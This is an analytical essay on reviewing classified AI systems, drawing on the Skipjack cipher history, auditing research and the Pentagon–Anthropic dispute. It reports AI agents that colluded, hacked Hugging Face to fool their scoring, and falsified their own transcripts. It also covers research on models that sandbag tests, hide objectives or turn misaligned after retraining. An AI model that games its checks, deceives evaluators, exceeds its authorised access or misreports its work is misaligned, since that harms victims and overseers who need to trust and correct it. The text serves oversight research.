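Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, did not know how the Skipjack cipher worked. After he and a colleague published a fair summary of an NSA briefing, the agency invited him to visit, gave him prototype computer cards that used the same encryption system, and agreed that he could publish his results. Since he could not study the cipher, he asked whether a user could keep its protection while shutting investigators out.

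Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that a user could replace the packet with a fake one that the receiving chip would accept. The chip does not know the sender's permanent key, so it cannot check whether the packet contains the right key for the call. It can check only the 16-bit checksum, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) chance of passing. The sender can test random strings on their own card until one passes, then send it in place of the real packet. Investigators would find only meaningless data inside.

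Each test took about 38 milliseconds, so finding a fake packet took 42 minutes on average. That was too slow for a telephone call but acceptable for email or stored files. Sixty cards working together could do it in under 45 seconds. With a 32-bit checksum, the same search would take one card about five years, but Blaze noted that a longer checksum would probably mean redesigning much of the system. He also found a simpler method for two people who both wanted to avoid wiretaps. The receiver could generate a valid packet and feed it back to its own card, so the sender never had to send one.

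Both methods defeated the government's access, which was the reason for building Clipper, but neither exposed anybody's messages. In June 1994, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had organized the panel, replied that the system still met its basic design objective (NIST, 1994). This answer was reasonable for telephone calls but much weaker for files and email.

Other outsiders contributed too. A member of an internet newsgroup had pointed out in January 1994 that the checksum might be too short. Frankel and Yung later carried out further attacks on Clipper in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*. Blaze thanked two of the panel's five members for comments on his paper, so cleared and uncleared experts did talk to each other.

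The managers of Bell Laboratories also had to defend Blaze to executives elsewhere in AT&T, who could not understand why he would publish a flaw in technology the company was selling. Clipper later failed in the market. Blaze thinks it would have failed anyway, because it required expensive hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free, and because the store of keys would have attracted thieves.

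#### What open analysts found later

The NSA declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues posted their first findings the next day in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). Within another week, they had an attack on a slightly different version of the cipher. Skipjack uses 320 XOR operations to combine data. In *Initial Observations on Skipjack* (1999), Biham, Biryukov and colleagues explain that removing three particular XORs would let an ordinary computer break the cipher in seconds. They concluded that Skipjack did not have a large margin of safety.

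Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, found an attack that works when one round is removed. It relies on a change that the cipher can never produce. Skipjack divides each block into four words, and two blocks that differ only in the second word before round 5 can never differ only in the first word after round 28. An analyst can therefore discard any key that would lead to this result, and studying enough pairs of blocks leaves only a small share of the keys to test.

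The attack was still far from practical. It was only four times faster than trying every key, needed at least 17 billion chosen blocks and used about two million terabytes of memory. It also did not work on all 32 rounds, because discarding the wrong keys would then take longer than trying every key. The panel's main conclusion held up, because nobody has publicly broken the full cipher by a practical shortcut.

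The open analysts showed how close Skipjack was to failing. The panel's report did not mention this, although the NSA may have known and considered 32 rounds sufficient. The analysts also had five more years of public research, and their method of using impossible changes was still new. Open analysis had mistakes too, and in 2001 another researcher found errors in several attacks that a second group had published. He could find them because both the cipher and the attacks were public. Outsiders could not have checked the classified parts of the panel's review in this way.

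| | Cleared panel (1993) | Blaze (1994) | Open analysts (from 1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew how the cipher worked | Yes | No | Yes |
| Examined investigators' access | Briefed, but postponed its assessment | Yes, with a prototype card | No |
| Could publish everything they learned | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main result | No significant weakness in the cipher | Users could block investigators' access | An attack on 31 of 32 rounds |

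The three groups asked different questions at different times, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, Blaze had the least access to the design and found the fault that did the most damage to the project. The panel could probably have found it too if it had finished reviewing the whole system. Its narrow task seems to have mattered more than its clearances. But without declassification, nobody outside the government would have learned how thin the cipher's safety margin was.

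### How far the comparison with AI holds

Officials running a secret AI project would have some of the same reasons to hide bad news as the Atomic Energy Commission did. A failed alignment test could embarrass the agency, lead to lawsuits or threaten its budget. A small panel with a few weeks to review the system would have to rely heavily on the developer's own tests, as the Skipjack panel did.

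Model weights are much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Making plutonium takes reactors and chemical plants, and a government can count how much it has, but someone who steals model weights can make any number of copies. An agency therefore has a stronger reason to limit access to the weights, even for reviewers. Blaze's work with the prototype cards suggests a partial solution, because he could experiment with the system without seeing the cipher inside. Reviewers could likewise question a model without receiving its weights, though this would not reveal every fault.

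Publishing an AI model is also riskier than publishing a good cipher. The panel found that messages would stay safe even if everyone knew how Skipjack worked, but it warned that publication would let others build compatible devices that gave the government no access. Published weights create a similar problem, because users can remove a model's safeguards and keep its abilities. Openness helped analysts judge Skipjack with little risk to its users, but releasing a dangerous AI model could harm people who never chose to use it.

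The government owned almost everything in the early nuclear programme, while private companies own today's leading AI models. These companies have commercial secrets of their own and may not want reviewers to publish what they find. But millions of civilians use models similar to the ones that agencies buy, so agencies could learn about some faults from ordinary use. This could not have happened with the hydrogen bomb, which had no civilian users. Civilian use would not reveal a fault that came from secret training or appeared only in military work.

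AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons or ciphers. Sixteen years passed between Sandia's 1974 warning and the Drell panel, and many of the same weapons were still in service. The Skipjack design that analysts studied in 1998 dated from 1987. Developers may replace a frontier model within months, so even a one-year review could describe a model that nobody uses any more. The voluntary US scheme of June 2026 gives officials up to 30 days with a new model. The Skipjack panel spent 37 days on a cipher that fits on a few pages and that the NSA had already studied for years.

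The hardest difference to overcome is that alignment has no settled test. Weapon engineers had a target of one in a million for the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. Cryptographers agree that an attack must be faster than trying every key, and they can check a claimed attack by repeating the calculations. But an AI model may pass every alignment test because it is aligned, because the tests missed the problem, or because it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. A cleared panel could honestly report that it had found nothing wrong, and outsiders would have no agreed way to judge how much that meant.

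## What reviewers must see: audit experiments and incident investigations

In experiments called auditing games, one group hides a fault in a model and another looks for it. A report of no faults is stronger evidence if reviewers with the same access have found faults hidden this way.

The argument about access is older than most of these games. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds:

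- With black-box access, reviewers send the model inputs and read its outputs.
- With white-box access, they can also study its weights and internal activity, and retrain it.
- With outside-the-box access, they can see how the developer built it, including the training data, documentation and internal test results.

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading its code. Nobody can try every input, so testers must guess which ones will expose a fault. A developer that knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise for developers worried about leaks, in which reviewers can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

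*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits. It treats them as the minimum because they show how a system behaves in practice, work on any type of model and carry less risk than audits with deeper access. It does not settle when reviewers need that deeper access.

### Finding a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the AI systems that grade a model's answers during training. They first gave it documents about supposed grading errors, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these errors. It later exploited others for which they had never rewarded it, so it seemed to have learned a general aim, not just a set of habits.

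Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking odd behaviour with prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. The fourth team could only query the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

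One team's failure is weak evidence, since the team may have been unlucky. The winning teams had both weights and data, so we can't tell from the game which mattered more. The game may also have made data searches look too useful, because the training data contained documents about the errors that the model exploited. An objective that arose by accident might not leave such an obvious trace.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

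The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without any access to the suspect model's internals, by using another AI model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that studied or altered the internals gave mixed results. They raised success with the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but one designed to make models more honest cut overall success to 22.3 percent.

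These results seem to favour black-box audits, but the best tools needed more access than a normal chat window gives. They made the model continue raw text or begin its answer with the tester's chosen words, which a commercial service may not allow. The investigating agent was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often failed to use the evidence that its tools produced. Human specialists might have learned more from the model's internals. None of the tools in *AuditBench* gave access to training data, which may have been the winning teams' biggest advantage in the earlier game.

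Success also depended on how the model had acquired its fault. The best tool caught more than 80 percent of hidden behaviours in models that had learned them from written descriptions. It helped much less with models that had learned them from example conversations, especially after stronger training against confessing. Reviewers of a real model would not know how it had acquired a fault, so they could not use either result as their own chance of success.

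A model's written reasoning can make black-box audits easier. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in medical models and found a strong correlation (0.79) between how often a model mentioned its bias in its reasoning and how well black-box audits worked. An agency that gave cleared reviewers only a model's final answers would withhold one of their best clues.

### Finding deliberate underperformance

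A model could pass a test for dangerous skills by hiding its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game on this problem that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with outside partners.

A red team trained five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that a model had a hidden ability, the red team had to show that it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with the password. The other three models performed as well as they could but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

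A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the underperforming models. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity, but not retrain the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. After another 80 person-hours in which it could retrain the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

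Retraining was still the most useful method. After training on a single correct answer from the relevant test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so reviewers could use retraining to remove sandbagging, but an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Training on answers from other tests did not work. To find out how well a model could plan a secret cyber operation, cleared reviewers would therefore probably need correct examples of such planning and permission to retrain a copy of the model. If an agency only let them query the model, the result might be reassuring but mean very little.

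Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, so they could not estimate a general detection rate. The red team also trained its models directly to deceive testers. A model that developed sandbagging on its own might reveal the sandbagging in its reasoning, or it might adapt and resist retraining.

False alarms about harmless models matter as well as missed faults. The earlier calculation comparing 200 reviewers with five covered only the chance of finding a real fault. If a small cleared team often raised false alarms, officials might stop listening to it, and nobody outside the programme could check who was right.

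### When retraining changes more than intended

After reviewers approve a model, an agency may adapt it, for example by training it on military documents or asking for fewer refusals, as the Pentagon has done. If the changes affect the model's behavior beyond the intended task, the original approval may not apply to the new version.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested violence as a quick way to get money and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained the model on similar examples in which the user asked for the insecure code for a computer security class.

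Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in several ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it in models trained on bad advice in various fields, but not in models trained on good advice in the same fields. In one case, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread easily between subjects, but much less between types of task.

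The size of the effect varies greatly. Domingues and colleagues retrained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They expressed each change as a share of the room a model had to get worse:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived users in 20 percent of its answers before retraining and 60 percent afterwards, the change would be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.565 for one model to 0.001 for another, with no clear link to model size. The most resistant model may have changed so little because its unusual design let the retraining method reach only part of it. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and relied on AI judges, so the exact figures are uncertain.

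A short test can miss these changes. The models retrained on insecure code had an average misalignment score of zero on eight standard questions, but the fuller test found more discrimination. Domingues and colleagues also cite research in which attempts to fix emergent misalignment only hid it until certain cues appeared in the prompt. A military setting could contain such cues, so reviewers would need realistic military prompts as well as the final version of the model.

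Removing a model's refusals on one topic can also reduce its refusals on others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, trained two small models to stop refusing on one topic at a time. When one of them stopped refusing most safety-related requests, its refusal rate on questions about bias also fell, from 96.5 to 39.5 percent. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 59.1 to 58.0 percent, so an ordinary check of its abilities would have shown little sign of the change. The study measured only refusals, and a model that refuses less is not necessarily deceptive or hostile.

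No known public study has tested a military version of a model for emergent misalignment, but the defence contractor EdgeRunner AI has published other kinds of tests. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open OpenAI model that the company retrained on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, and reports tests of its military knowledge and general skills, such as mathematics and following instructions. The company's *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often three military models refused soldiers' questions and argues that such models should never refuse. EdgeRunner keeps most of its military test sets private for national security reasons, but US service members and civil servants may ask to audit them.

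Training a model on military material might be harmless. A battlefield medicine manual is not bad advice, and Domingues and colleagues found almost no change in models retrained on good answers. The classroom version of the code experiment also suggests that a legitimate reason for a request can make a difference. But researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment, so an agency would have to test its own version of the model.

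### The Hugging Face incident

In an auditing game, investigators know from the start which model to examine, but after a real incident they may not. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI did not at first know that it was responsible.

OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately on a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and looked for ways to cheat, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

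The main events were:

- July 8 to 13: The agents began to work together and later attacked Hugging Face.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems.
- July 20: OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it, and it said so publicly the next day.
- July 29: OpenAI agreed terms for an outside investigation with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.
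- August 26: OpenAI published its own report, and METR and Redwood published theirs.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble.

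OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the activity, but the models ran with reduced safeguards during the test. A military model on an air-gapped network could also run with reduced safeguards. If it damaged only classified systems, no outside company would be there to raise the alarm.

#### What the investigators received

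Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The company gave them 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers at some length. They could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

The first set of about 285 transcripts was very incomplete. The investigators checked it by picking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Many of those agents were missing from the set, and a larger check by OpenAI indicated that the transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, which let the investigators link 99 out of 100 random messages to an agent. They also discovered that some agents had falsified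 parts of their own transcripts.

Cleared reviewers could use the same method to check whether an agency had given them complete records. They would need two sources the agency had collected separately, such as messages and transcripts, and permission to ask for more when they did not match. A large collection of files would not be enough. The first batch of transcripts was already too long for three people to read.

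The raw records also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, Fortune reported that the agents had been looking for answers to their test. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could fool it. Trying to fool the scoring is more worrying for alignment than copying answers, because it is closer to evading oversight.

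OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It limited the scope to June 26 through July 13 and left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether its safeguards were adequate and whether its planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should trace misconduct back to its causes in training, and that this could take weeks or months. Evaluators already embedded in the laboratory might be able to start sooner.

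OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they noted, the company took out nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the text. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

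### Which checks would still work

The table compares three settings. In the public setting, anyone can use the model, but the developer may keep the weights and training data private. In the second, only cleared reviewers can examine the model, and I assume they get the access they ask for. In the third, only the builders can examine it. "Evidence" means an experiment or a real incident involved similar access, though none took place in a classified programme. "Inference" means the entry follows from the setting or from reasoning about it.

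| Check | Public | Cleared reviewers only | Builders only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Finds some faults and misses others (evidence) | Fewer testers, but they can use secret tasks (inference) | None (inference) |
| Study of internals | Possible only with published weights (inference) | Possible, with mixed results (evidence) | Possible, but nobody checks the conclusions (inference) |
| Review of training data | Usually impossible (inference) | Can help to find a hidden objective (evidence) | Possible, but builders may overlook their own mistakes (inference) |
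| Incident reports | Victims and users can raise the alarm (evidence) | Useful if the records are complete (evidence) | Builders may miss or ignore warning signs (evidence) |
| Replication | Works when others have the method and a suitable model (evidence) | Needs a second cleared team and access to the model (inference) | Builders can only repeat their own work (inference) |

Secrecy would hinder replication more than any of the other checks. Betley and colleagues used a retraining service that OpenAI sold to its customers to discover emergent misalignment, and other groups soon reproduced it in models that anyone could download. If a classified programme had made the same discovery and kept it secret, civilian developers might not have known to test for it.

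## Pentagon contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

The contract under which the armed forces buy an AI model partly determines how much an overseer can learn about it. The Pentagon has published little about its contracts with AI developers, but a news outlet's lawsuit and two court cases brought by Anthropic have made some of the terms public.

### What the Pentagon has bought

The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the companies agreed to build military prototypes of their best models for logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". The contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI ran for two years.

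On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo. It ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract to buy AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under this clause, a vendor gives up its own list of banned uses, and only the law limits what the military may do with the model. In May, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to supply AI for its classified networks.

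The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a portal it opened in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's military version of ChatGPT, joined on August 31, 2026. The Pentagon has cleared all three to handle sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT Mil mainly helps with documents on planning, policy and logistics, and staff can also use it to fill out travel forms.

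Officials promised that ChatGPT Mil would offer "a familiar commercial experience", so it is one of the military models whose faults civilian use could reveal.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the Pentagon's AI contracts. In September 2026, it published a heavily redacted, updated version of OpenAI's contract, in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document suggests that both sides agreed on February 6 to an updated contract with the same version number.

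OpenAI denies accepting the clause. A spokesperson told Biddle that the document was an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had removed it from the signed contract. However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing on the released documents marks them as drafts. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to check.

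The documents therefore show that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but not that OpenAI promised to deliver one. They also show how hard it is for outsiders to establish a basic fact about a military model, even with a lawsuit and the paperwork.

A request for fewer refusals can be reasonable. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to adapt the service to the CDC's work. An intelligence analyst who needs a summary of a violent threat has a similar problem.

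The retraining experiments suggest that training away some refusals may weaken others or even produce emergent misalignment. Counting refusals only on military tasks would not reveal either effect.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for this work. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but kept two bans:

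- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.
- **Lethal autonomous warfare.** The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes this as Claude identifying a target, deciding that it meets the conditions for an attack, and launching the weapon by itself. Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for this.

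Both bans restrict how the model may be used, but Anthropic's reasons for them were partly about alignment. A model that gathers more data than its user wants is not doing what the user intended, even if the surveillance is legal.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract language from December until early March.

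A military operation in January worsened relations. Anthropic gave the court press reports identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a conversation with another software supplier. The records submitted to the California court do not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or the model's abilities. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

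On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

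### The orders against Anthropic

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have covered cloud companies that sold Claude to civilians and also had military contracts.

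On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
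| Court that heard the case | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27 | The Pentagon won on September 25 |

The day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The talks failed anyway, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

### Judge Lin's ruling

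Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the orders on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the orders. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

Judge Lin found no evidence that the company could do this. As Anthropic had told a federal appeals court in April, it has no control over Claude after deployment, and a deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it. The government stopped defending this part of the memo and argued instead that Anthropic might put a hidden fault into a future model. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but still objected that it no longer trusted the company.

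Lin concluded that officials had lost this trust largely because Anthropic criticized them in public. In his memo, Michael complained about the company's "hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated its right to free speech and that officials had denied it a proper chance to respond before they acted. She also found that the company did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

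The government's behaviour after the designation also weakened the case for it. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. Lin thought officials would be unlikely to do this with a company they seriously suspected of sabotage.

Under her ruling, the Pentagon could not use these orders to drive Anthropic out of all federal and defence business. It did not have to buy Claude and could still choose other vendors in the ordinary way.

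### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

In April, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The judges said the financial risk to one company mattered less than the risk of courts managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on February 28.

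The panel upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their interpretation of the statute has five main steps:

1. The law covers risks from "any person", so Anthropic does not have to be an adversary.
2. It covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control".
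3. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of written principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as making nuclear or biological weapons.
4. That training controls how Claude works and can deny a government user the help they asked for, which is an effect the law describes.
5. The company's motive does not matter. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", as RedState reports.

The majority also noted that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, and that the January operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative news site PJ Media, says the refusals involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.

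On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended, according to PJ Media. The law's wording gives her some support, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction, and readers usually take such a phrase to mean more of the same kind of thing. Anthropic had argued that Congress was concerned with hostile acts like these, whereas the company openly tells customers what Claude will refuse. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "adversary" into one statute and "any person" into the other.

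The different statutes explain much of the conflict between the two courts, but not why Lin saw retaliation where the majority saw a failed contract negotiation. One reason may be that Lin was also judging the public orders by Trump and Hegseth, which were much broader and far more openly hostile to the company than the designation before the D.C. Circuit. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling against the wider ban remains in place.

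The majority's reasoning could apply to any frontier model that a developer has trained to refuse requests. Before excluding a supplier, an agency head must decide that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But if judges defer heavily to the agency on both points, these conditions may not restrain it much. The reasoning also does not distinguish a company's policy preferences from its alignment work, so it could cover a developer that trains a model to stop and ask before a dangerous action, because that is also a way of controlling how the model works.

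The ruling does not forbid such training. It lets the Pentagon turn away a vendor because of it.

### Events since the ruling

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, Foretek reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

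The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request apparently still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would agree to rehear the case. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch.

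#### When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The six-month phase-out should have ended in late August. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported a new target for classified work. On October 5, an official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to a copy of the BBC's report on MyJoyOnline (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). A spokesperson told MeriTalk the same thing (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

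People familiar with the work told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude the previous week, including in operations against Iran. If they were right, the Pentagon stopped using it at the end of September or in the first days of October, more than seven months after Trump's order.

The delay came partly from how contractors had built Claude into other systems, including Maven, the Palantir-run platform the Pentagon uses to organize intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such models "are not just plug and play". Another former official recalled concerns inside the Pentagon about moving to OpenAI and other tools.

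This matters for alignment oversight because finding a fault in a model is of limited use if the agency cannot stop using it. The Pentagon would probably have moved faster if it had discovered that Claude was sabotaging its work. But commanders at war might have argued for keeping a suspect model until they had a replacement.

### The military's case and the company's

The military's best argument is that soldiers cannot depend on equipment that may refuse a lawful order for reasons its maker has chosen. A commander can plan around a vehicle's range or a radar's blind spot more easily than around a model that applies general principles to situations nobody tested. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the institute, argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business,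 but should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. If an attack were minutes away, people could die because of the delay. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

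Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's right to make those decisions. Amodei said the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

Anthropic's strongest point is about reliability, which is also the military's main concern. A weapon that attacks the wrong target has failed, just like one that does not fire. The developer knows from training and testing its model where it tends to go wrong, and the Pentagon would want the same kind of warning from a missile maker. But a missile maker would normally explain its product's limits and let the customer decide whether to accept them, whereas Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to be bound by its warning.

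Both sides sometimes treated contract terms and trained refusals as the same thing, although they cause different problems. Lin found that the two bans for military users existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A contractual ban could lead to a lawsuit or a complaint, but it would not make Claude stop in the middle of an operation, as a trained refusal could. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", that would not by itself have removed any trained refusals, and a replacement model might refuse requests too. The Pentagon was evidently aware of this problem when it asked OpenAI for minimal refusals.

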